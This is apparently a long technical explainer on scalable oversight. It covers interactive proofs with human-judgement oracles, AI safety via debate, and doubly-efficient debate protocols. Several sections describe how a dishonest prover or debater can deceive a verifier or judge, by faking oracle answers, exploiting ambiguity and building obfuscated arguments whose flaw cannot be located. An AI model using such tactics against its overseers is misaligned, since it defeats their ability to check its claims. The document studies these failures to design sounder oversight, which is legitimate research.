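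The verifier now needs the polynomial's value at the point (5, 3, 2). But there is no formula to put these numbers into, and the contract has no passage numbered (5, 3, 2) to show the lawyer.

The value does exist. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with the lawyer on all eight passages, and its value at (5, 3, 2) is a weighted sum of the eight answers:

| Passage | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
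|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −8 | 16 | 12 | −24 | 10 | −20 | −15 | 30 |

The value is 1, the sum of the weights, if the lawyer approves every passage, but 25 if the lawyer rejects only passage 011. Since none of the weights is zero, the verifier has to ask the lawyer about every passage to know the value. With v variables, the last step of sum-check therefore takes 2ᵛ judgements, as many as counting without a prover.

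GKR fails for the same reason, because there is no formula for a gate that asks a lawyer.

### Claims that no single prover can prove

A different protocol would not solve the problem in general. Suppose the claim is that an oracle answers "no" to every 100-bit question, of which there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, which asks the oracle at most, say, a million questions. At least one question therefore has less than a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being asked.

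If the oracle's answer to that one question changes to "yes", the claim becomes false, but a cheating prover can behave exactly as the honest prover did before. The verifier can't detect the change unless it asks that question, so it almost always accepts.

Sum-check can prove the similar claim that a formula has no solution, because even one solution would almost always show up at a random point of the field. But a single changed answer from an oracle stays hidden among 10³⁰ others.

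This argument shows that no protocol for the claim works with every oracle. In 1988, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed a single oracle with which every protocol fails for some problem in coNP, and therefore in PSPACE. Shamir had not yet proved that IP = PSPACE, so theorists knew in advance that any proof of his theorem would have to use more than queries. Chang and others showed in 1994 that IP and PSPACE also differ, with probability 1, when coin flips determine the oracle's answers, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) recount in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*.

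A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The reasoning is that the verifier depends on people, and we can question people but can't turn them into polynomials. This is a rule of thumb, and it applies only where the checking depends on human judgement. It doesn't apply when an AI system claims to have factored a number, because a program can check the factors.

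### An output that depends on every answer

PSPACE includes computations that no real prover could finish, but Barbara and colleagues showed that feasible computations are not, in general, easier to prove. They work in the random oracle model, where the oracle's answers are random and independent. For any time limit T, there is a T-step computation that no interactive protocol can verify with substantially fewer than T oracle queries, even if the verifier may otherwise take any amount of time polynomial in T.

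Suppose each of a million passages has a yes-or-no answer, and the prover claims that the number of yeses is even. If the number is odd, the prover can pick a passage at random, pretend its answer is the opposite, and then follow the honest prover's program. If the verifier asks about 10,000 passages, it has a 1% chance of asking about the one the prover chose. Otherwise the conversation is the same as for a true claim, so the verifier accepts.

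This cheating prover does no more work than an honest one, so the impossibility also holds for argument systems. Cryptography doesn't help because the prover can cheat without breaking it.

Barbara and colleagues also showed that, for claims that some hidden solution exists, the prover's messages can't in general be much shorter than T bits, even if the verifier asks many more than T questions.

### Spot-checking a million judgements

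Chen and colleagues avoid these results by restricting either the computation or the oracle. The even-or-odd claim is hard to verify because one wrong answer reverses the output. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover can change the output of such a computation only by lying about more than a fraction ε of the answers, so the verifier can catch it by checking a few at random.

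Their simplest protocol for robust computations goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the prover the key for a collision-resistant hash function.
2. The prover runs the computation, writes down every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to this list by sending the root of its hash tree.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root, that the computation asks the questions on the list when it receives the answers on the list, and that it then accepts.
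4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals the questions and answers there, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Step 3 treats the answers as data and involves no oracle, so it is an ordinary statement that Kilian's protocol can handle. Only the verifier's random checks test whether the list matches the lawyer's real opinions.

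Suppose the computation uses a million judgements, ε is 1%, and the verifier checks 200 judgements at random. If the claim is false, more than 10,000 answers on the list must be wrong, because the output would still be correct with 10,000 or fewer wrong answers. The chance that all 200 checks miss the wrong answers is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,375 checks, it falls below one in a million. At a minute each, 200 judgements take less than three and a half hours, while a million would take one person about eight working years.

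The number of checks depends only on ε, so a billion judgements would still need 200. With robustness of 0.1% instead of 1%, the number would rise to 2,000.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In many tasks, the next question depends on the last answer. If a lawyer finds a clause ambiguous, the next question may be about the definitions that the clause uses. A single wrong answer can then change thousands of later questions, and it isn't obvious how many errors the resulting list of answers contains.

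Chen and colleagues count an answer as an error only if it is itself wrong. If the prover lies about the clause and then truthfully answers the questions that follow from the lie, the list contains one error. This matches what the verifier can detect, since each later answer agrees with the oracle. But counting this way makes robustness much harder to achieve. The output must stay correct however the prover's lies change the later questions, as long as the lies make up no more than an ε fraction of the answers, and those lies can include the few early answers that determine everything after them.

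With commitments, each question can depend on earlier answers without adding steps. The commitment's root fixes the whole list before the verifier picks any positions, and Kilian's protocol confirms that each question follows from the answers before it.

Hash commitments can't bind a prover with unlimited computing power, so Chen and colleagues instead use an interactive proof of proximity against such a prover. In this type of proof, the verifier reads only a few positions of a long input and is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the input is far from every valid one.

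If all the questions are known from the start, the true list of questions and answers is fixed, and the prover can't choose another. The proof of proximity determines which positions the verifier reads. The prover supplies those entries, and the verifier checks the answers with the oracle and uses GKR to confirm that the questions are correct. This works because computing the questions doesn't involve the oracle.

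When the questions come in two rounds, the verifier can't use GKR to confirm the second-round questions, because they depend on the oracle's answers in the first round. Replacing GKR with a second proof of proximity would only guarantee that the second-round questions follow from some list close to the true first-round list. Many lists are that close, and they can lead to different questions. The prover could wait to see which positions the verifier reads and then choose whichever list suits it.

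To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum of each round's list at the beginning. The checksum is long enough that no two lists close to the same list share it, so only one nearby list matches. This holds however much computing power the prover has. The protocol then works backwards from the last round of questions to the first, where GKR can complete the verification.

The table compares the protocols, including the one for low-degree oracles described below. Q is the number of oracle questions in the computation, and d is the number of rounds they are spread over. The figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors, question length and security parameters.

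| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's time | Messages back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | all provers | 1/ε | εQD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, d rounds of questions | all provers | d/ε | d(εQD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with commitments | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 | n | log n |

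The verifier needs a lot of computing time to resist provers with unlimited computing power. For a million questions, ε = 1% and a circuit of depth 1,000, the term εQD is ten million before including the factors that the table omits. But the number of human judgements stays small, and each judgement takes far longer than a multiplication.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

For computations that aren't robust, Chen and colleagues offer another protocol, which requires the oracle O to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that lists the questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It also commits to a polynomial F that lists the answers. If the prover is honest, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z in the field. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks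 a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and checks with one oracle query that O(G(u)) = F(u).

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101 and the questions are 3 and 5. Then G(z) = 2z + 1 and F(z) = (2z + 1)², which gives the answers 9 and 25. A prover that wants the second answer to be 24 could commit to 15z − 6, which equals 9 at z = 1 and 24 at z = 2. This polynomial agrees with the correct one only at z = 1 and z = 27. If the verifier picks u = 7, the prover has to reveal G(7) = 15 and the false value 99. The oracle gives 15² = 225, or 23 modulo 101, so the verifier sees a mismatch and rejects.

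The query was about 15, which isn't one of the computation's questions. The lawyer couldn't answer this query in sum-check, but the protocol assumes that the oracle can, so human judgement can't serve as the oracle. A database can, because there is always a low-degree polynomial that agrees with its entries, but someone has to evaluate that polynomial. As with the eight passages, its value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier would need a trusted server to go through the entire database for this one query. The server can't do this in advance, because G(u) depends on the questions that the prover committed to.

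Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

### What the honest prover pays

In all four protocols, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit. But this running time counts each oracle answer as a single step, however much work it takes to produce. The prover has to run the computation before it can prove anything, so it needs all million answers. In the low-degree protocol it may need even more, because constructing F can take as many queries as the size of the circuit times the degree of the oracle.

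If the oracle is a person, somebody still has to provide eight years of judgements. The protocol would save the verifier's time, but it would reduce the total human work only if the prover could predict people's judgements, as an AI system might.

An honest prover sometimes mispredicts an answer, and the verifier rejects the claim after one mismatch. With 200 random checks, the verifier rejects about 18% of true claims if the prover mispredicts one answer in a thousand, and about 87% if it mispredicts one in a hundred.

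The verifier could allow a few mismatches, since the output is robust anyway. In 2,000 checks, a prover that is wrong on 0.1% of answers would have about two mismatches, and one that is wrong on 1% would have about twenty. A limit of eight would nearly always separate the two. The honest prover would then use most of its computation to learn to predict human judgement well enough to stay within the limit.

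### Are real judgements robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people. Human judgement is error-prone, so a result that changes with a handful of answers doesn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The contract shows the limits of this idea, because the claim "every passage is sound" isn't robust. A single unsound passage makes it false. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and 99 lawyers vote on each. Changing 50 votes on one passage, about 0.05% of all the votes, can reverse the result. ε must therefore be below 0.05%, and the verifier needs about 4,000 checks, four times as many as asking one lawyer about every passage would take. More lawyers wouldn't help, because the total number of votes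 grows as fast as the number needed for a majority.

Averages are much more robust. If a report passes when at least 60% of a million judgements are favourable, and 70% are, changing 1% of the answers doesn't change the result. But the verifier could find out whether the report passes without a prover, by asking about a random sample. The protocol is most useful between these extremes, where the result tolerates errors but a long computation decides which questions to ask or how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are like this, and report no experiments.

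The oracle model also overstates how consistent people are. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but UK AISI lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among the bottlenecks in human supervision. If a lawyer gives the prover one answer and later gives the verifier a different answer to the same question, the honest prover appears to have lied.

Shared errors are worse, because the protocol can't detect them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research on making AI safe includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people consistently approve a certain kind of bad argument, the prover's list and the verifier's checks will agree. The verifier then learns the result of the computation based on people's actual judgements, and that result may be wrong.

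The verifier must also have a description of the computation. This description specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, so the verifier lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do.

### Signed answers and secret data

Chiesa and colleagues propose another way to use only one prover. If the oracle digitally signs each answer, the prover can collect the answers and prove that it has a valid signature for each. The verifier then doesn't have to query the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. The protocol is an argument system based on collision-resistant hash functions, and it requires trust in whoever holds the signing key.

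Signatures also let the prover keep its data secret. Spot checks can't do this in general, because they show the verifier some of the questions. If a company claims to have a molecule that passes every test, a question about the molecule reveals its structure.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that without signatures this problem is unavoidable for some computations, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself. A cheating prover could pick a molecule at random and pretend it passed. The verifier can detect this only by asking about that molecule, so a protocol that catches the cheat must also lead the verifier to the honest prover's molecule.

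Trusted hardware could sign millions of answers from a database or an AI model with little computation. A lawyer would have to make and sign each judgement, so reducing the verifier's work would again not reduce the human work.

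## What did the original debate proposal assume about the honest debater?

A single prover can't convince a verifier that an oracle answers "no" to every 100-bit question, because the verifier would almost certainly miss a lone "yes". A rival prover can name the exception, and the verifier then has to ask the oracle only one question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to compete in this way. It showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, but only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When people later acted as the debaters, those arguing for wrong answers could often build arguments with a flaw that neither side could find.

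### Two debaters and a judge

In the basic game, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Copies of one system can play both sides, as when programs for the board game Go improve by playing against themselves. The debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one.

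Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Debater A says Alaska and debater B says Bali, which sounds warmer. A replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The debaters never discuss the beaches, the prices or the other destinations, because each attacks only the point it thinks is weakest in the other's case. The possible arguments and counterarguments form an enormous tree, and the judge sees one path through it.

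Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered this an empirical question when the judge is human, but they could prove a version of it for a judge that follows a fixed algorithm.

### Deciding a formula by taking turns

Suppose the judge is any polynomial-time algorithm. Every PSPACE problem translates into a quantified formula. Debater A argues that the formula is true and chooses values for the "there is" variables, while debater B argues that it is false and chooses values for the "for all" variables. They choose the values in the order the variables appear. The judge then puts these values into the condition that follows the quantifiers, and A wins if the condition holds.

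In a debate over the statement "for all x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", B has to choose x first, so A can choose the opposite value for y and win. With the quantifiers in the other order, A has to choose y first, so B can give x the same value and A loses. The interactive proof of the first statement needed three polynomials modulo 101, while the debate takes two bits.

The same reasoning covers any number of variables. If the rest of the formula is true and begins with "there is", A can pick a value that keeps it true. If it begins with "for all", it stays true whichever value B picks. So A can keep a true formula true until the end, and by the same argument B can keep a false one false. The judge needs no coin flips, and the result is always correct if the honest debater plays perfectly.

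The number of statements in a debate determines which problems the judge can decide. Without debaters, the judge can decide only problems in P. One statement from A extends this to NP, any fixed number of alternating statements extends it to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a number that grows polynomially with the length of the question extends it to PSPACE. Like interactive proofs, debate in this form can't decide problems outside PSPACE.

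Complexity theorists studied such contests long before anyone proposed them for training AI. In 1981 Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described machines that alternate between "there is" and "for all" choices, and proved that these machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to studying arguments between two provers with unlimited computing power. It adds that Feige and Kilian proved stronger results in 1997 for an efficient verifier that judges competing provers, again with no limit on the provers' computing power.

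### Why the result survives an oracle

Sum-check stops working when the condition involves a lawyer's opinion, because the verifier ends up at a point that doesn't correspond to any real passage. In a debate, every variable is still zero or one at the end, so the judge can show the lawyer an actual passage. If A claims all passages of a contract are sound, B names one that isn't, and the judge asks the lawyer about it.

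Debaters can also handle long computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. They use cut-and-choose, except that B picks which half to examine. B knows where the error is and leads the judge to the faulty step, whereas a random choice would nearly always miss a single error. If that step is a question to the lawyer, the judge asks it and compares the answers. The theorem therefore relativizes, as long as the questions fit into polynomial memory.

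The theorem requires the computation to be deterministic. Irving and colleagues note that if each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but they doubt that real systems could learn to debate this way.

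### The cost of optimal play

The judge has little work to do because B knows where the error is, but B may have to do an enormous amount of work to find it. In the formula game, a debater choosing a value has to find out which choice leaves the rest of the formula in its favour. The obvious way is to search the tree of all possible continuations. With 60 variables, the tree has 2⁶⁰ final positions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The judge examines only one of them, but a computer that examined a billion per second would take more than 36 years to search them all.

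A smarter search can often check fewer positions. If the two sides choose alternately and A always tries a winning value first, A has to check only the combinations of B's 30 choices, which is 2³⁰, or about a billion, positions. Nobody knows a method that guarantees such good guesses. As with interactive proofs, anyone could simulate the whole conversation, so if both sides could always play optimally in polynomial time, P would equal PSPACE.

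One example in the 2018 paper is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and B says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. But to play either role honestly, a debater has to know the exact counts. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

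"AI safety via debate" openly assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Its theorem allows them "arbitrary computational power", and it calls the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since practical machine learning was not expected to solve all of PSPACE. The hope was that the strength of the models would be the only limit, not the judge's ability to supervise them. The paper lists theoretical models without unlimited debaters as future work.

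The assumption matters for training because a system can learn only strategies it can compute. The theorem guarantees that honesty wins under perfect play, but it does not cover debates in which both debaters play imperfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) made a time limit part of the definition, which requires the debater with the correct answer to have the higher expected payoff even when its strategy must run within that limit.

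### A debate over six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. Only the debaters saw the image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels that weren't blank, up to a total of four or six. The judge, a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels, chose the digit that looked more likely.

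The debaters used Monte Carlo tree search, without any training. This method plays out many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge's network to evaluate the result of each. For every image, it played three games against each of the nine possible lies. With six pixels per game, that comes to about 1.6 million trial continuations for one image and one order of play. An image with 100 usable pixels allows about 8.6 × 10¹¹ sequences of six, so even here the search covered only a tiny fraction of them.

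| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change its digit | Honest wins, liar must keep its digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column isn't entirely comparable with the first. In the last column, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, but the liar won if any of its nine lies succeeded. In the middle column, the judge could pick any digit and the liar won whenever the judge was wrong, and debate still raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points.

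The experiment showed that a debater that knows more than the judge can help the judge, even against a liar with the same knowledge. But it couldn't test what happens when the debaters themselves don't understand the question, because both could see the whole image and easily tell when a digit was false.

### Physics questions with human debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed testing such methods without waiting for better machine learning, by having people play the AI systems. A team at OpenAI did this in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The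 team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

Free discussion fell well short of this, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore introduced rounds in which each side supported its answer with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round covered only one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

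Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. For example, "the displacement of the iceberg" could include the air inside it or not, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked. To stop this, the team added cross-examination, which let debaters question a copy of their opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued. With human debaters, a teammate or a replay of the debate had to stand in for the copy. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs that may be exponentially long.

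The remaining difficulty was that a debater could see that an argument's conclusion was wrong without being able to point to the flaw, and under the rules the argument then stood. Beth Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was convinced that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she wrote an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. It led to the wrong conclusion, but she couldn't say which step was at fault.

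### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument is a false argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither has enough computation to find the flaw. Their simplest example uses prime numbers.

One can often tell that a number is composite without knowing any of its factors. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 8,051, the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 must be composite. The remainder doesn't directly give the factors, 83 and 97. Stronger tests based on similar ideas work quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

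Suppose A claims that a number x is prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so A can defend the claim by splitting the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and asserting that none contains a factor of x. B chooses an interval to dispute, A splits it into ten smaller ones, and so on until one number is left. The judge then divides x by that number.

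For 8,051, B could find the factor 83 by trying every candidate up to 89. But if x is a 2,048-bit product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each, there are more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates, and only one is a factor. B runs the primality test and knows that one of A's ten claims is false, but to know which one, it would have to learn roughly where the factor lies. If it could do that in every round, it could factor x.

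B can only guess which interval contains the flaw, and if it guesses wrong, everything A says from then on is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the chance of finding the flaw at 1/qᵈ, where q is the number of intervals in each round and d is the number of rounds. Here q is 10 and d is about 308, so the chance is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. A doesn't know the factors either and has done almost no work, since cutting a range into ten parts takes a few divisions. The 2018 theorem still holds because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor x and win, but when debaters can't factor x, A can lie far more easily than B can refute the lie.

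### Making any false claim hard to refute

The trick doesn't depend on factoring. Suppose A wants to defend a false claim F and knows a statement P that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. A claims both "P" and "if P, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because if P is true the second is false, and if P is false the first is.

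A can defend each claim in the same way. To defend P, A picks another undecidable-looking statement Q and claims both "if Q, then P" and "if 'if Q, then P', then P". Both claims are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on Q. So if P is false, after 20 rounds there are about a million claims, only one of which is false, and B has no idea which.

A dishonest debater can do something similar with counting problems. Suppose both debaters can count exactly in small intervals but only estimate in large ones. A exaggerates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so that each half is too high by about 4, each quarter by about 2, and so on. After 20 halvings, roughly 8 of a million small intervals have a wrong count. According to Barnes and colleagues, B will probably miss all the errors once the number of rounds is well above the logarithm of the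 number of errors (here, log₂ 8 = 3). The same strategy works in the 2018 paper's example of counting primes if the debaters have good estimates instead of exact counts.

Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe for debates in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds natural, would be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. It asserts the subclaim, argues that its answer follows, and repeats the process. Eventually it either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to prove anything.

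For all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, the researchers built arguments whose flaw could apparently be found only by examining every claim. This is suggestive evidence, but the researchers built the examples themselves and report no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Someone with a better grasp of the physics might have found them.

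### "There is a flaw somewhere"

Letting B win by saying that one of the claims must be false, without naming it, would not solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument. Suppose the honest side proves that x is composite by showing that a primality test is reliable and then running it. The dishonest side replies that some step must be wrong, though it can't tell which. If the judge accepts such objections, no long argument can win, and if the judge rejects them, obfuscated arguments win.

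Checking steps at random hardly helps, because every step in a true argument is correct and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

In a debate about whether a number is prime, the judge can rely on a primality test. The proof that the test works is short enough to check completely, and a debater who can't find an error in it is probably wrong. Failing to find a factor of a 2,048-bit number is much weaker evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. They are more worried about the physics debates, in which the true and false arguments looked alike.

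### Asking for a different argument

If the judge asks A to prove its claim in another way, A can easily come up with another obfuscated argument. For example, it can sort the candidate factors by their last digits instead of dividing them by size, and the false claim is again impossible to locate.

Asking B for a positive argument works better. In the factoring example, B can present the primality test, and Barnes had her perpetual motion argument. If B's argument is short and convincing, the judge can decide the debate from it. Otherwise the judge has to weigh two long arguments against each other as a whole, and debate was supposed to replace that task with a small, specific question.

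Experts also often know things for reasons they can't easily turn into steps for a layperson. A physicist may sense that one approach to a problem is cleaner because she has solved hundreds like it. An honest debater may have relied on such intuitions to reach an answer and must then construct a longer argument without them, so the judge can't require debaters to present the reasoning that actually led them to their answer.

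### Testing whether A really knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a more inventive reply, in which B challenges A to solve similar problems. In the paper's factoring example, B secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in some interval. B knows the answer because it chose the primes. If A wrongly claims that there is no factor, B has caught it in a lie. If A admits that it doesn't know, its confident claims about x look doubtful.

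B must be able to produce problems with known solutions that A can't tell apart from the real ones, and this isn't always possible. For example, suppose the task is to find an input whose cryptographic hash has some fixed, rare value. B can't create such a problem together with its solution, because finding even one solution is too hard. But if the target value may vary, B can choose the input first, compute its hash and use that as the target.

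Even when B can create the problems, A might admit that it doesn't know their answers but still insist that it knows the answer for x. The judge would need some reason to believe that the two problems are equally hard. One commenter below the post concedes that nobody knew how to state such an assumption usefully.

The same discussion covers giving B more computing time. This helps B find a better answer when answers improve gradually with effort, as in a search for the best design. But in factoring, B makes no progress for almost all of the extra time, until it suddenly finds a factor.

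B could also assign probabilities to A's claims instead of naming a false one. A later protocol designed to withstand obfuscation is based on this idea.

### Distrusting long arguments

If obfuscated arguments need many steps, the judge could refuse to trust long arguments. This would block most obfuscated arguments, but also many true ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments for the physics questions, each with more than 20 claims even with large parts missing. Errors in a few of these could have overturned the conclusion. In one argument, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was whether it was almost 100% or 96% certain, so the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

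A less drastic rule is to trust a long argument only if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Random checks then have a good chance of finding an error, as they do for robust computations. But Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are robust or short enough.

For arguments that aren't robust, the debaters must be able to check every step. If they run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which Merlin sends Arthur a single written proof and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using coin flips. This is a severe restriction compared with the original theorem, which covers PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger than MA.

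Within that limit, debate can still save the judge work. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance and read each other's. The honest debater can then find and quote the faulty passage, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest. Barnes and Christiano's side of the discussion agreed that this works, provided the debaters can write down the whole argument in terms the judge understands.

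## Can an honest debater win in polynomial time?

If someone can write out an argument in steps that a person could check, an honest debater can win in little more time than it takes to work through those steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge examines only one step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, released in 2023 and published in a revised version in 2024.

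### A time limit for the honest side only

Debater A argues that the answer to a question is yes, and debater B argues that it is no. Both debaters and the judge can query an oracle for human judgement. The definition keeps track of the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle. It sets two conditions, for some probabilities c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

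- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest A makes the judge accept with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability that the judge accepts to at most s, whatever A does.

The opponent's computing time is unlimited in both conditions. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge's running time grows in proportion to the length of a single question to the oracle. The judge should also need far fewer questions than the computation uses, ideally a fixed number.

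In an interactive proof, soundness requires nothing of the prover. In a debate, it requires an honest B who objects to false claims.

When a debater queries the oracle, an AI system predicts what a person would say, but when the judge queries it, a person answers. Training therefore uses only as many human judgements as the judge asks for, however long the debaters compute. After training, the developers still run the debate but no longer ask people anything, and they trust A's answer unless B objects.

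### Bisection

The first protocol, bisection, is cut-and-choose with B picking the half to examine.

For example, suppose a computation starts with 3 and eight times replaces the current number x by x² + 1, modulo 101. The correct sequence is 3, 10, 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 71, 93. A falsely claims that the result is 25, and the debate goes like this:

1. A says that the number after four steps is 2. This is correct, so B disputes the second half, which runs from 2 to 25.
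2. A says that the number after six steps is 27. The correct number is 26, so B disputes the two steps from 2 to 27.
3. A says that the number after five steps is 5. This is correct, so B disputes the step from 5 to 27.
4. The judge calculates 5² + 1 = 26 and decides for B.

B only has to run the computation once and compare A's statements with its own record. If the number A states is correct, the error comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. The disputed stretch therefore always starts from a correct state and ends in a false one. If B doesn't have room to store the record, it can rerun the disputed stretch each time. Because the stretch keeps halving, this only multiplies B's work by a small constant.

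For a computation of T steps, an honest debater on either side takes time proportional to T log T. The log T factor comes from tracking the position in memory. The judge reads about log T memory states, so its time is proportional to the memory size times log T. For a billion steps with a megabyte of memory, the judge reads about 30 megabytes of states, which a program can check for consistency. Only the last step may require asking a person, and the judge asks at most one question.

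No known proof with a single prover matches these costs and is sound against every cheater.

The same search had already appeared in cryptography. In the refereed delegation of Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, a client gives a computation to several servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If two servers disagree, the client searches for the first step where their runs differ and carries out that step itself. The servers send short hashes of their memory instead of the full contents, so the client avoids most of the reading, but soundness then depends on the hash function.

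### Cross-examination

In the second protocol, A writes out the transcript of the whole computation at the start. B names one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and the judge checks only that step.

In the example, A could write 3, 10, 0, 1, 2, 5, 27, 23, 25. Every number after the false 27 follows correctly from the one before, so checking one step at random would reveal the error only one time in eight. B compares A's transcript with its own, finds the first difference, and names the step from 5 to 27. The first difference always marks a wrong step, because the number before it is correct and the rule would have produced the correct next number.

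The judge must be allowed to read selected parts of the record, since reading all of it would take as long as running the computation. The judge then takes time proportional to ℓ log T, where ℓ is the length of a question to the oracle. The memory size and the number of rounds no longer matter. The honest debater again needs about T log T time.

Suppose the claim is that the number of yeses among a million human judgements is even. A single prover can't convince a verifier that asks far fewer than a million questions. With two debaters, A lists all the answers and records after each one whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even. If the claim is false, A has made an error in either an answer or the count, and B points to it. The judge checks only that point, which at a minute per judgement takes one minute of a person's time instead of eight working years.

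### When people give different answers

People disagree, so the third protocol treats a human answer as random. Each query to the oracle picks a person at random and records their answer. A now claims that the computation would output yes with probability at least 2/3, while B claims that the probability is below 1/3.

Random steps gave the original debate proposal trouble, because a liar could choose convenient outcomes that each looked plausible. The new protocol takes the choice away from both debaters. For each step of the computation, they do the following:

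1. A states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most A's probability, they record "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. B either lets the debate continue or objects to A's probability.

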